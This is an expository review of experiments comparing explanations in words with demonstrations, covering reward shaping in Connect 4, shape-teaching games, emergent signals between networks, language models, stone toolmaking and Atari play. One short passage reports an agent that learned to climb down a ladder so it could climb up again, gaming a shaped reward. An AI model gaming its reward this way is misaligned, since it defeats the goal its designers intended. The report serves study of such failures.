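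One way to check a written explanation of an agent that does not itself write is to translate the explanation into something a program can test. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) describes a method that extracts rules from an explanation and assesses whether they are correct. A person who reads "because the floor was wet" cannot check that explanation unless they see the robot on a wet floor without a sign.

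### One set of concepts for rewards and for players

In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) used the same explanations to train an agent and to teach people. They built these explanations from concepts, meaning ideas that a human expert would recognise, that apply to many states, and that relate to the goal. In the board game Connect 4, where players drop tokens into columns and try to get four in a row, "blocks an opponent's win" is a concept, but "token in column 6" is not because it has no connection to winning.

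The system learns to match moves with sentences. One neural network turns the states before and after a move into a list of numbers $s$, and another turns a sentence into a list $e$ of the same length. Training minimises the average of

$$(\lVert s - e \rVert - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 0 if the sentence fits the move and 1 if it does not. Matching pairs thus end up close together and the others about one unit apart. For a new move, the system retrieves the nearest sentence from a fixed list. It writes nothing new, so it cannot invent facts in the way a language model can, but it can pick the wrong sentence.

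If a move stops the opponent from winning, a person would read "Play column 6 because it blocks the opponent from a win," and the agent would get 5 points. The points come from a table that gives 10 for a win, 5 for a block, 1 for three in a row or control of the centre, and 0 for a neutral move. The researchers found these values by trial and error. Giving an agent intermediate rewards like these, instead of only a reward for winning, is called reward shaping.

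The agent was MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. With the extra rewards, it needed about 200,000 fewer training samples to reach a similar win rate in Connect 4, according to the paper's text, though a figure caption lists the difference as about 200 training steps. The system retrieved the wrong sentence for 13.9% of moves during training, but the agent learned about as fast as one whose rewards came from error-free rules.

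The other game was Lunar Lander, in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft gently. The agent did about as well as one trained with the game's standard reward function. This was expected because Das and colleagues had derived their concepts from that function and kept its values. Retrieval was almost perfect, so the agent received nearly the same rewards.

Turning a reason into a reward can also backfire. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers advised an agent to go up whenever it was on a ladder, by raising its estimate of the value of climbing. The agent began climbing down so it could climb up again. A person would probably have understood that the point was to get to the top.

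For the studies with people, Das and colleagues recruited 75 novices for Connect 4 and 105 for Lunar Lander, with 15 in each condition. Participants played two practice games and three scored ones, watched an expert agent play with or without explanations, and then played three more scored games. The table gives the change in their average points per move:

| Explanation | Connect 4 | Lunar Lander |
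|---|---|---|
| None | −0.039 | −0.051 |
| The action only | −0.041 | −0.049 |
| The action and its value compared with other actions | −0.104 | −0.067 |
| Concepts identified by expert-written rules | 0.256 | not tested |
| Concepts retrieved by the system | 0.215 | −0.043 |
| Retrieved concepts, grouped over several moves | not tested | 0.100 |
| Retrieved concepts, only the most urgent | not tested | 0.034 |
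| Retrieved concepts, urgent and grouped | not tested | 0.156 |

In Connect 4, people who read the retrieved concepts improved significantly more than those who read nothing, only the action, or the action and its value. In Lunar Lander, the full sentences made no difference. Almost every move brought the craft closer to the centre, slowed it down and reduced its tilt, so participants kept reading nearly the same long sentence. They improved significantly only when the researchers both cut the sentences down to what mattered at that moment and combined repeated moves into one instruction, such as alternating the left and right engines for the next four steps. Participants in all conditions tended to believe they had improved, including those who had not.

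The scoring somewhat favoured the concept explanations. People earned points according to the same reward functions that trained the agents, so in Connect 4 the explanations named things that scored points, such as holding the centre. People may have improved partly because they learned what earned points. The share of games they won would have been a more independent measure.

### How the two versions differed

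The agent and the people got different content in both projects. In search and rescue, the student agent received every test on the path and needed them all to apply the rule. People read a selection of those tests, along with a goal that the language model had inferred. In Connect 4, the agent received 5 points for a move but was not told that it had blocked a win. People were told that the move blocked a win, but not that it was worth 5 points.

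People did worse with explanations closer to the one the agent received. The complete path in words helped them less than the edited explanation, and the values of actions did not help them at all. Neither student agent was given an explanation in words, because neither could read, so these experiments don't test whether words would help an agent that understood them. GPT-4, which could read, explained the searching agent far better from a path in words than from raw state-action pairs.

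The search-and-rescue tests also differed, as they usually do, because the student agents did the job while people predicted the next move. Connect 4 is the fairer comparison, since Das and colleagues had both agents and people play the game. But the numbers people saw in Connect 4 were MuZero's estimates for whole moves, not the points attached to each concept, so "blocks a win: 5 points" might have taught them more than the sentence alone.

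## A rule taught in words or by showing, to people and to neural networks

In search and rescue and in Connect 4, the agents and the people received different information, so those experiments could not isolate the effect of words. A fairer test is to have a teacher explain the same rule in words to some learners and demonstrate it to others. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Show or tell?*, with people as both teachers and learners. In their chess example, a player can teach a beginner how rooks move by dragging one along a row and then a column, or by saying that rooks move along rows and columns. But castling has so many conditions that watching it once or twice would hardly reveal the rule.

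### Teaching a partner which shapes to collect

The researchers paired strangers online, one as the learner and the other as the teacher. The learner steered a figure around a screen to collect shapes worth +1 or −1 point each, and could see the shapes but not their values. The teacher could see both but could not collect anything.

Each shape was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, and a hidden rule gave it a value based on these features. A round began with five shapes in each corner of the screen. The learner had 30 seconds to plan and eight seconds to move, and then both players saw the score. In one group, the teacher then typed messages, which the learner could not reply to. In the other, the teacher replayed the round while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner gave the value of each of the eight kinds of shape, or answered "don't know".

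The rules had complexity scores of 1, 4 or 6, based on the length of the logical formula needed to express each rule. Of the 227 pairs in the final sample, 208 completed all ten rounds. Learners who received messages knew significantly more about the rule at the end, and their advantage grew with the rule's complexity.

Sumers and colleagues estimated these effects with a logistic regression, which models the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The coefficients were 0.38 for the form of teaching, −0.29 for each point of complexity and 0.11 for the interaction between the two, all with p < 0.001. They coded words as +1 and demonstration as −1, and measured complexity from its average of 3.67. At complexity $c$, the logarithm of the odds therefore differs between the two groups by

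$$2\,[\,0.38 + 0.11\,(c - 3.67)\,]$$

Converting this back to odds gives the third column of the table. The last column gives the number of kinds of shape that a learner could get right with the best rule based on a single feature. (The third example rule is invented, but has the structure the researchers used.)

| Complexity | Example of shapes worth +1 | Odds of a correct answer, words compared with demonstration | Correct with one feature |
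|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pink shapes | 1.2 times | 8 of 8 |
| 4 | Solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes | 2.3 times | 4 of 8 |
| 6 | Triangles, except hollow blue ones, plus solid blue squares | 3.6 times | 6 of 8 |

For the simplest rule, messages and demonstrations worked about equally well. For the most complex rule, someone who would get 50% of the answers right after demonstrations would get about 78% right after messages. These figures are approximate because they come from a regression in which the advantage of messages is assumed to grow steadily with complexity.

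The researchers also worked out which rule each learner's answers implied. Learners who had watched demonstrations tended to settle on rules that scored about half a point lower in complexity, though the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.045). Learners in both groups oversimplified the most complex rules, but those who had watched demonstrations oversimplified the intermediate ones too. Teachers may have contributed to this, since they might decide that a rough rule is good enough to earn points.

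### How many rules an example leaves open

The number of possible rules helps to explain the pattern. Three features with two options each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of shape. A rule gives each kind one of two values, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. Each time the learner finds out the value of a new kind, half of the remaining rules are ruled out. After $k$ kinds, $2^{8-k}$ rules remain, which is 128 after the first, 32 after the third, 2 after the seventh and a single rule only after the eighth. Seeing the same kind again rules out nothing, and a teacher who plays well mostly collects the kinds worth collecting. The sentence "pink is good, blue is bad" gives all eight values at once, if the learner knows what the words mean.

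In practice, people do not treat all 256 rules as equally likely. Suppose a learner assumes that only one feature matters. That leaves six rules, since the valuable shapes could be the pink, blue, triangular, square, solid or hollow ones. If the teacher collects a solid pink triangle, three of the six remain. If the teacher then collects a hollow pink square, only "pink" fits. The learner has identified the rule from two well-chosen examples instead of eight.

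The same assumption leads to mistakes when the rule is more complex. If solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes are the valuable ones, any rule based on a single feature is right for four of the eight kinds, which is no better than guessing. For the most complex rule, in the last row of the table, "triangles are good" is right for six kinds, so a learner can misunderstand that rule and still do fairly well on the final test.

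Over ten rounds, demonstrations could in principle have revealed the value of every kind. But learners had to notice what the teacher collected and skipped, remember it from one round to the next, and work out what the shapes had in common. With the messages, they didn't have to do most of this work.

How much an example reveals also depends on who chooses it. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had people teach three short bead patterns by making one ten-bead necklace that contained them all. Suppose the patterns are 000, 11 and 001, where 0 and 1 are the two bead colours. The necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain all three, but the first also fits 13 wrong sets of patterns and the second fits 46. People who made necklaces for teaching tended to choose simple ones, and 295 other people learned more from these than from necklaces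 made by a computer model of teaching. But a single example was still ambiguous, and learners identified only about one pattern in three.

Choosing examples for teaching can help agents as well. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found in experiments that people performed a task differently when they were trying to teach it than when they were just doing it, and that standard inverse reinforcement learning programs learned better from the teaching demonstrations. The record an agent leaves while doing its job isn't designed to teach. Most demonstrations in the game with shapes weren't either, since teachers usually just tried to score as many points as possible.

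For simple rules, the gap between words and examples can be small. Tessler, Bridgers and Tenenbaum (2020), in *How many observations is one generic worth?*, told some people that an invented kind of bird, the "fep", has white wings, and showed others one to four feps with white wings. They asked both groups how likely the next fep was to have white wings. The sentence had about the same effect as two or three birds that someone had deliberately pointed out, which is close to the two examples that identify "pink" in the calculation above. The researchers expect that for broader categories, such as mammals, people would need more examples, and more varied ones, to match the effect of a sentence.

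Words can also replace many examples. In *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet* (Chopra, Tessler and Goodman, 2019), each teacher studied 50 labelled pictures of creatures and then explained to a student in an online chat which creatures belonged to a species. The students had seen none of the pictures, but they were only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the teachers on new creatures. The conversations took 57 seconds less on average than studying the pictures, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the teachers had to click on all 50.

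The students picked up their teachers' mistakes too. Of 50 new creatures that both judged, students disagreed on average with their own teacher on 11.1 and with other teachers who taught about the same species on 13.5. Examples with correct labels would have given the students a chance to notice the errors.

### When the teacher sees something different

Sumers and colleagues suspected that words worked because teachers could name features such as "pink" and "hollow" instead of pointing to particular shapes. To test this, they ran a second experiment in which some teachers could see each shape's position and value (+1 or −1) but not its colour, form or fill. The learners saw the same screen as before. This time the experiment used only the simple and intermediate rules, and 284 of 298 pairs finished.

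Hiding the features made teaching in words much less effective, but not teaching by demonstration (interaction coefficient 0.34, p < 0.001). Even with the simple rule, pairs who used words without shared features collected fewer points over the ten rounds than pairs who used demonstrations. Without shared features, teachers using words gave locations instead, such as "top left the top 2 are negative", which helped little in the next round because the shapes had moved.

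These teachers could still have passed on everything the learner needed. One of them listed the value of every object in every round, which is more information than any replay could provide. Most found this too laborious. They typed more than the teachers who could see the features, but their learners understood less. The result was the same when the researchers excluded teachers who had misunderstood the task, and in a further study with a more orderly layout that made particular shapes easier to refer to.

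Demonstration was largely unaffected because it required little of the teacher. Of 1,430 demonstrations, 1,078 (75%) earned the highest possible score for the round, which a teacher can do without knowing what the shapes look like to the learner. With the intermediate rule, people who gave demonstrations found the game easy, but people who watched them found it hard. Teachers and learners who used words agreed that the game was easy when both could see the features and hard when only the learner could.

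An agent that does its job well is in much the same position as these teachers. Its actions can serve as demonstrations without extra effort, but anyone watching has to work out the rule behind them.

In an earlier experiment, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in a paper also called *Show or Tell?*, had found the same effect with a different rule. Circles were worth points, triangles nothing and squares less than nothing, while the colour determined how many points a shape gained or lost. The values ran from −10 to 10, and learners had time to visit only one of four clusters in each round. The researchers analysed 164 pairs and 111 people who played alone. The average scores over ten rounds were:

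| | Teacher saw shapes and colours | Teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played alone and saw only shapes and colours also averaged 59, so learners who got messages from a teacher who could not see these features did no better than people with no teacher. Hiding the features lowered the scores of pairs who used messages by 41 points, while pairs who used demonstrations scored 7 points more. These changes differ by 48 points, which is also the regression's estimate of the interaction.

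When the teacher could see everything, messages and demonstrations led to nearly the same score, unlike in the later study, but people learned different things from them. People who watched demonstrations tended to favour circles in general, which was evidently enough to score well. Only people who got messages from a teacher with the full view gave enough weight to the most valuable combination, which was pink circles for half of the players and yellow circles for the rest. However, some of those teachers concentrated on the best shapes and forgot to mention until late, if at all, that triangles were worthless.

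Robots and people often perceive different things. The hospital robot might detect the wet floor through infrared light. An explanation that refers to the infrared reading would mean little to a nurse, but she could still see which corridor the robot avoids. Sumers and colleagues suggest demonstrating the general behaviour first and then correcting details in words. Neither experiment tested this combination, and both concerned rules about features with familiar names, not the physical skills that people usually teach by showing.

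### Neural networks that invent their own signals

The advantage of words might come from the vocabulary people share before the game begins. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) removed this shared vocabulary by using neural networks as both teacher and student. The networks had never seen English and had to develop their own way of communicating.

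In their game, every colour and every shape has a value, and an object is worth the sum of the two. With three of each, the colours are worth −6, 0 and 6 in some order, and the shapes −3, 0 and 3. If red is worth 6, blue 0, circles 3 and triangles −3, then a red triangle and a blue circle are both worth 3. The student has to pick the most valuable of three objects without knowing the values. The teacher knows the values but not which three objects the student will face, so it cannot name the right choice and has to send something that helps with many possible choices.

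The researchers compared two kinds of message. One, which they call "language", was a string of tokens from a vocabulary of 80, none of which had a meaning at the start. The other was a set of demonstrations, each showing three objects and which one the teacher would choose. The researchers trained the teacher and the student together over 128,000 games, so the pair could learn both how to send a message and how to use it. They then tested the pair on combinations of values that had not come up in training. A score of 0 meant the student chose no better than at random, and 1 meant it always picked the best object.

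The first experiment used four colours and four shapes and varied the length of the message. Students improved as messages grew to about ten tokens or two demonstrations. Demonstrations the teacher had learned to select worked better than ones picked at random, although students kept improving as they received more random ones. Tokens and selected demonstrations did about equally well when messages were short, but tokens worked better when messages were longer. The number of possible messages doesn't explain this advantage, because five tokens can form only about 3 billion strings, while there are about 450 billion ways to pick five demonstrations.

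The second experiment fixed the message at ten tokens or two demonstrations and made the game harder by adding colours and shapes:

| Colours and shapes | Possible combinations of values | Possible sets of three objects | Better on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of each | 36 | 84 | Demonstrations |
| 4 of each | 576 | 560 | Tokens |
| 5 of each | 14,400 | 2,300 | Tokens |
| 6 of each | 518,400 | 7,140 | Tokens |

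With three colours and three shapes, tokens and demonstrations worked about equally well on the combinations used in training, but demonstrations worked better on new ones. Training covered only about 29 of the 36 combinations (80%), and the networks apparently invented token messages that suited those but did not extend to the rest. This problem disappeared as the game grew. Students that received tokens did about as well with five colours and shapes as with four, and only slightly worse with six, while students that received demonstrations did steadily worse.

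A rough calculation shows why two demonstrations stop being enough as the game gets harder. Suppose each one rules out two-thirds of the possible combinations. Two demonstrations then leave 4 of the 36 combinations in the easiest game, but 57,600 of the 518,400 in the hardest. The researchers similarly explain that the number of possible demonstrations grows much faster than the number of useful generalisations, such as "red is good". They report the same pattern when they allowed longer or shorter messages.

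The third experiment varied how much the teacher knew by changing the share of combinations used in training, from 70% down to 5%. Students that received demonstrations did much worse once the share fell to around 20%, and at 5% they chose at random. Students that received tokens also got worse, but stayed well above chance. One likely reason is that the demonstrations showed the teacher's own choices, so a teacher that played badly demonstrated bad choices. But the student trained on the same limited set of games, so its own inexperience may also have contributed.

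In one run with 5% of the combinations, the teacher used only two different token messages. Two messages can answer only one yes-or-no question, so each must have covered a large group of combinations. To see what such messages might mean, the researchers examined two messages from a teacher trained on 80% of the combinations. It tended to send one when red, blue, squares and circles were valuable, and the other when green, squares and pentagons were. The messages gave a rough indication of what was valuable without listing the individual values.

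Like the agents in the earlier experiments, these networks learned without natural language. Except in the easiest game, they learned more from signals that summarised which features were valuable than from examples of good choices, much as people learned more from a stated rule. This advantage applies when examples are scarce. An agent that trains by behavioural cloning may see thousands of state-action pairs instead of two, and the networks' steady improvement with more random demonstrations suggests that extra examples can make up for some of the difference.

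### How invented signals differ from natural language

The tokens are less like English than the word "language" implies, because a token means something only to networks that have trained with it. Training also adjusted the teacher's network directly by passing the student's errors back through the messages, which cannot happen between two people.

Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, studied networks that have to do without this direct connection. The idea for the game in that study came from people who had lost most of their language. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning…*, tested two adults with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. The adults saw one list of numbers turn into another, guessed the rule and tried it on new lists. One found 19 of 25 rules and the other 39 of 40, results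 comparable to those of people without brain damage. One also drew the rules, such as reversing the order of the numbers. People can therefore learn some fairly abstract rules from examples without much use of language, though both adults had grown up with language, which may have helped them acquire the concepts.

In Capone's version, one network sees examples of a change to a grid of coloured squares, such as a rotation followed by a change of colour. It sends eight symbols from a set of 32 to a second network, which has to make the same change to a new grid. The second network got 19.1% of new three-step changes exactly right when errors could pass back through the symbols, and 15.8% when the first network learned only from whether the second succeeded. Networks that had not taken part in the original training could also learn the code. They solved 11% to 15% of the new changes, compared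 with about 0.4% when Capone shuffled the messages.

A newcomer could therefore learn the pair's code, but only by training on thousands of messages. The code also did not work like English, in which a speaker who knows "rotate" and "recolour" can combine them to describe a change that involves both. In Capone's code, the message for a two-step change contained the message for one of its steps only 2% to 4% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. When the first network learned only from reward, its symbols also grouped the changes in ways that had little to do with English descriptions of them.

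Without the right training, the networks may not develop a useful code. When the first network learned only from reward and met changes of all lengths from the start, it drifted towards sending nearly the same message every time. The messages were then of no use to the second network, so varying them brought no reward. The second network's accuracy on new three-step changes was 2.3%. Starting with single steps, or adding a term to the training objective that favoured different messages for different examples, largely solved the problem. Capone found a similar drift in earlier experiments on people who passed an artificial language from one to the next. The language shrank from 27 distinct words to between two and five within ten generations unless the researchers filtered out words with more than one meaning.

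The number words that networks invent differ from natural language in the same way. In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (Mihai, Weber and Franzon, 2026), networks invented precise signals for the quantities they were trained on. For larger quantities, they typically reused the symbol for the largest quantity from training. Someone who has learned to count in English can build "forty-seven" from familiar parts without having heard it before. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) likewise reports that invented codes build meanings from parts much less systematically than natural languages do.

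People would therefore still need an explanation if invented signals replaced a record of actions. Someone would have to translate the signals, and a signal that groups situations in an unfamiliar way may have no short translation. Even a perfect translation of the tokens in Yu, Goodman and Mu's game would show only which features are valuable, not why.

### Networks that already know a language

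Language models can read a rule in English, so researchers can compare words and examples more directly. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), one model taught another a criterion for answering yes or no, either by stating a rule or by giving examples. Across 449 criteria, the second model recovered an average of 0.036 bits of information from the rule and 0.022 from four examples. Examples matched the rule only when the first model passed on all 30 it had, and only for some criteria. A rule with four examples did slightly worse than whichever of the two worked better alone, whereas in the experiment with feps, a sentence plus an example persuaded people more than the sentence alone.

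The choice of examples matters for these models too. According to *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), two models in the Qwen family were more accurate when shown examples that fitted only one rule than when shown the same number of examples that fitted several. The gap generally widened as the number of examples grew from two to eight.

But stating the rule can make training less effective when the aim is to teach a model to learn from examples. *Watch and Learn* (2026) describes a training method for a model that reads both images and text. The model has to work out the rule from demonstrations in images, because the text never states it. This raised its scores by 17.0 and 22.0 points on two measures. Adding the written rule to the same training material reduced the gains to 12.1 and 12.3 points, because the model learned to read the rule and relied less on the demonstrations. Training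 on the written rule without the demonstrations gave an average score of 61.5 on five tasks, compared with 59.0 before training and 76.2 after training on the demonstrations without the rule.

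## People learning toolmaking and video games with and without speech

Unlike a rule about coloured shapes, many physical skills are hard to put into words, and people usually teach them by showing, so wordless demonstration ought to work better for them. Stone toolmaking has become a common test because hardly anyone has tried it and researchers can weigh and measure the results. The maker, or knapper, hits a lump of flint (the core) near its edge with a hammerstone to split off a sharp flake. Human ancestors were making such flakes about 2.5 million years ago. Most researchers in this field want to know whether toolmaking favoured the evolution of language, but their experiments also measure how much present-day adults learn from watching.

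### Five ways to teach toolmaking

Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, assigned 184 students to one of five conditions, each of which added something to the one before. Every pupil had a core and a hammerstone to practise with. In the "reverse engineering" condition, pupils saw only the flakes their tutor had made. In "imitation/emulation" they watched the tutor work, but the two could not interact. In "basic teaching" the tutor could slow down, turn to give the pupil a better view and adjust the pupil's grip. "Gestural teaching" added gestures of any kind, and "verbal teaching" added speech.

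After five minutes of learning, pupils had up to 20 minutes to make as many good flakes as they could from one core. They then taught the next person in a chain of up to five or ten people. One of two trained experimenters taught the first person in each chain, and these are the estimates for that person:

| | Flakes only | Watching | Basic teaching | Gestures | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
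| Total quality of flakes | 13.0 | 15.7 | 15.4 | 19.8 | 23.6 |
| Number of usable flakes | 15.8 | 18.3 | 19.6 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| Usable share of flakes | 55% | 58% | 72% | 72% | 73% |
| Usable flakes per minute | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.55 | 2.95 | 3.37 |
| Share of the core used | 44% | 46% | 53% | 51% | 59% |
| Chance that a hit yields a usable flake | 3% | 4% | 6% | 7% | 10% |

Learners who watched a tutor did not do clearly better on any of the six measures than those who saw only the finished flakes. With speech, the total quality of the flakes learners made was nearly twice as high as with finished flakes only, and each hit was several times as likely to succeed.

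Part of that gain came without words. The share of flakes that were usable rose from 58% to 72% once the tutor could slow down and adjust the pupil's grip, and gestures and speech added almost nothing to it. About half of the improvement in the success of each hit, from 4% to 7%, also came without speech.

The tutors' pay may have widened the gap between watching and teaching. In the three teaching conditions, tutors earned more if their pupils did well. In the watching condition, they earned more if they performed well themselves, because the researchers wanted them to concentrate on their own work. The watching condition is therefore fairly similar to watching an agent do its job, but it may underestimate what a person can learn from a demonstration designed to teach. The two experimenters also co-wrote the study and necessarily knew how they were supposed to teach each pupil.

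The benefits of teaching faded along each chain, and by the fifth person performance was similar in all conditions. In the chains with speech, people said less as the chain went on, and a smaller share of their advice was correct. Advice about striking near the edge survived longest. People soon stopped passing on the right angle between the struck surface and the side of the core, and the fact that ridges on the core carry the force of a blow. Morgan and colleagues suspect that five minutes was too short for pupils to consolidate what they had heard. They also accept that the conditions might have converged after much longer training.

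### Knowing where to strike and being able to do it

To split off a flake, a pupil has to know where to strike and be able to strike there at the right angle and with enough force. A pupil who fails may lack the knowledge, the physical skill or both, and most of the measures in the table don't show which.

In *Teaching to make stone tools*, Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017) tried to separate the effects of watching, gesture and speech. Their 30 beginners had to copy an expert's "alternating method", in which the knapper turns the core over after each flake and strikes the scar it left. Ten people only watched, ten could also exchange gestures with the expert, and ten watched, listened and asked questions. Everyone worked on identical bricks, so differences between stones could not affect the results. Each pupil had one session of five to 15 minutes beside the expert and, half an hour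 later, a session alone.

| | Watching | Gestures | Speech | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flakes made by the alternating method, beside the expert | 5.6% | 58.9% | 79.6% | 92.9% |
| Flakes made by the alternating method, alone | 2.1% | 5.2% | 53.1% | – |
| Mass removed per blow (index) | 6.0 | 10.4 | 14.0 | 23.0 |

The people who only watched learned to make flakes. They produced 357 in total, compared with 347 in the gesture group and 341 in the speech group, but they needed more than twice as many blows as the speech group. They took flakes about equally from the two faces of the brick, as the expert did, apparently copying the part of the method that was easy to see. But they mostly struck the brick's original surface instead of a fresh scar, so they apparently missed the part that made the method work.

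The gesture group's fall from 58.9% to 5.2% is the most informative result. Like a word, a gesture can pick out what matters in a demonstration, but it usually refers to one stone at one moment. An expert who points can therefore guide a pupil through one brick without conveying that the right place to strike is always the last scar. Lombao and colleagues suggest that terms such as "percussion platform" (the surface that the hammerstone strikes) helped the speech group understand and remember the method.

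The gesture and speech groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.07) in mass removed per blow, which depends more on physical skill. So speech seems to have improved the pupils' understanding of the method more than their control of the hammerstone. This is far from certain, because each group had ten people and the measures don't fully separate understanding from skill. A pupil who aims for the scar but fails to split anything off leaves no flake to show that the aim was right. Asking pupils to mark their intended target before each blow would separate the two better.

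People can also know how to do something before they have the skill to do it. In *The Role of Verbal Interaction During Experimental Bifacial Stone Tool Manufacture*, Putt, Woods and Franciscus (2014) taught 24 beginners to make handaxes, larger tools worked on both sides, for an hour a week over five weeks. The instructor spoke to 13 of them and taught the other 11 silently, by demonstrating, pointing and handling their stones. An independent specialist who did not know about the experiment rated the handaxes and found no significant difference in quality between the groups. The groups' handaxes were also about equally symmetrical.

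The flakes left over from the work did differ between the groups. People in the speech group set up larger striking surfaces, apparently imitating the instructor, but could not yet control the blows these required. They had more failed hits and made thicker flakes. The silent group produced nearly twice as many pieces of waste, but its flakes were thinner for their size and improved more over the five weeks. Putt and colleagues conclude that speech encouraged beginners to copy techniques that were too hard for them. However, a teacher helped each person in the silent group, so the result is not evidence for learning by watching alone. Putt and colleagues add that the silent learners may still have talked themselves through the task in their heads.

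### Speech without gestures

In these experiments, speech always came with a demonstration. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018) tested speech separately in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*. They gave 71 students either no instruction or five minutes of instruction by speech alone, gesture alone or both, and then let them make flakes for up to 20 minutes.

| | No instruction | Speech | Gestures | Both |
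|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 23 | 27 | 11 |
| Usable flakes | 4.3 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Usable share of flakes | 15% | 19% | 27% | 30% |
| Cutting edge (mm) | 18.8 | 18.6 | 24.7 | 28.7 |
| Flake quality | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

People taught by speech alone did no better than the uninstructed group on any of these measures, and significantly worse than those taught with gestures on all of them. They were still more satisfied than the uninstructed group on two of three questions about their teaching. For this skill, an explanation in words was of little use to people who could not see what the words referred to.

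Adding speech to gestures brought no significant improvement either. Cataldo and colleagues point out that Morgan's team had not found a significant advantage of speech over gestures on any single measure, although it did find strong evidence of an advantage across all six. The new experiment cannot settle the question, because only 11 people received both speech and gestures. They averaged higher than the gesture group on three of the four measures, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

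Small samples are a problem throughout this research. In *Pedagogy in the Paleolithic* (2018), Beney, Putt and Stout had 17 people learn to make handaxes from videos, with spoken instruction or without sound, and did not find a significant effect on the handaxes. *Testing the effect of learning conditions and individual motor/cognitive differences on knapping* (2022) compared observation with active teaching in 23 people. Two hours of training was too short to show any improvement, though active teaching made people's methods and results more uniform.

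### Watching a game and reading the manual

Simple video games require less manual skill than toolmaking. Players press a few keys, and much of the difficulty is working out what the objects do and how to win. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) remarks that people learn the Atari game Frostbite faster if they first watch an expert for a few minutes. Two of the researchers had watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube.

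Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, put this to a proper test. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding hostile animals. One group started cold, a second watched a video of someone else playing, and a third read the original instruction manual and answered questions to check that they had understood it. A fourth group also started cold, but with the animals blurred so that players could not recognise them. The scores are for each person's first game:

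| Preparation | People | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 356 | 167 to 545 |
| None, with blurred animals | 63 | 417 | 216 to 618 |
| Video | 72 | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 |
| Manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 |

The 86-second video showed a game played by another participant, not an expert, that had scored better than 79% of those in the first round. Viewers' first scores were about three times as high as those of people who started without help (p = 0.002). Players without help took about five minutes to reach a similar level. The viewers clearly learned from seeing actions and their consequences, without any words.

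The manual led to a higher average than the video, but the intervals overlap widely. A rough calculation from them gives a p-value of about 0.10 for the difference. The comparison also slightly favours the manual, because only its readers had to show they had understood.

Tsividis and colleagues argue that viewers did more than copy successful moves. Because the manual also helped, they suspect that people used both sources to build a mental model of how the game works and then planned with it. The manual result shows that a description of the game is enough to improve play, but it is only indirect evidence about what the viewers learned. Changing a rule after the video would be a better test, because someone who had only copied moves would keep making them.

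### Messages to the next player

Unlike a manual, most explanations from people who are still learning are incomplete or partly wrong. Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, studied what happens when players pass on unfinished knowledge. They arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person had two lives in each of ten unfamiliar games and then wrote a message for the next player, starting from the message they had received. Players could add to that message, correct it or delete it, and earned a bonus if the next player did well.

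The first players won almost 20 levels across the ten games, and the number rose by about 1.5 with each new player in the chain. Later players also needed fewer key presses to win a level. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average person playing alone with unlimited lives, and used about the same number of lives. The messages evidently passed on much of what players would otherwise have learned from their own mistakes.

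Many sentences in the messages told the next player what to do, about as many as described how the game worked. The two kinds predicted the next player's success about equally well (regression coefficients of 0.87 and 0.78), and message length made no difference once these were accounted for. These results are correlations, and they rely on a language model that sorted the sentences with 78.5% accuracy, but they suggest that words are useful partly because they can give instructions without reasons.

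The study had no comparison group that learned without language. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that players might have made the same progress without it, and they propose testing this with replays of earlier games. Judging by the evidence from Frostbite, replays would probably help, but nobody knows whether they would preserve as much knowledge across eight players as language did.

Artificial agents can also build on such messages. In *Language and Experience* (2025), model agents played ten games under similar conditions. Each agent had two lives and left advice for the next. Over ten generations, the agents improved in every game that the first had not already mastered. Some games had two good strategies, and when a message described only one, later agents sometimes neglected the other and did worse for a while. A recording of several games might have shown both.

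### What people know before they watch

People could have worked out by themselves some of what they seem to learn from a demonstration. Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022), in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, gave 28 people a piece of glass, a cobble, a block of granite and a box held shut by a rope, with a reward inside. Nobody showed or told them how to make a tool. All 25 people who had never seen knapping tried some form of it during the four-hour session, and 22 of them made a cutting tool and used it. The two people who had never heard of stone tools made their first ones after 21 and 23 minutes.

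This may explain why watching added so little in Morgan's experiment. Pupils who saw only finished flakes already knew that hitting one stone with another makes a sharp edge, and could work out a lot from that. Watching the tutor's quick blows showed other pupils little more, because the details they lacked, such as the angle of the struck surface, are hard to see at that speed.

Some kinds of prior knowledge matter in games too, but not all. Blurring the animals in Frostbite made no significant difference, perhaps because the game's birds behave little like real ones. However, players could still recognise the water, ice floes and igloo. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), researchers removed more of the cues that players rely on, and the time people needed rose from two minutes to over 20.

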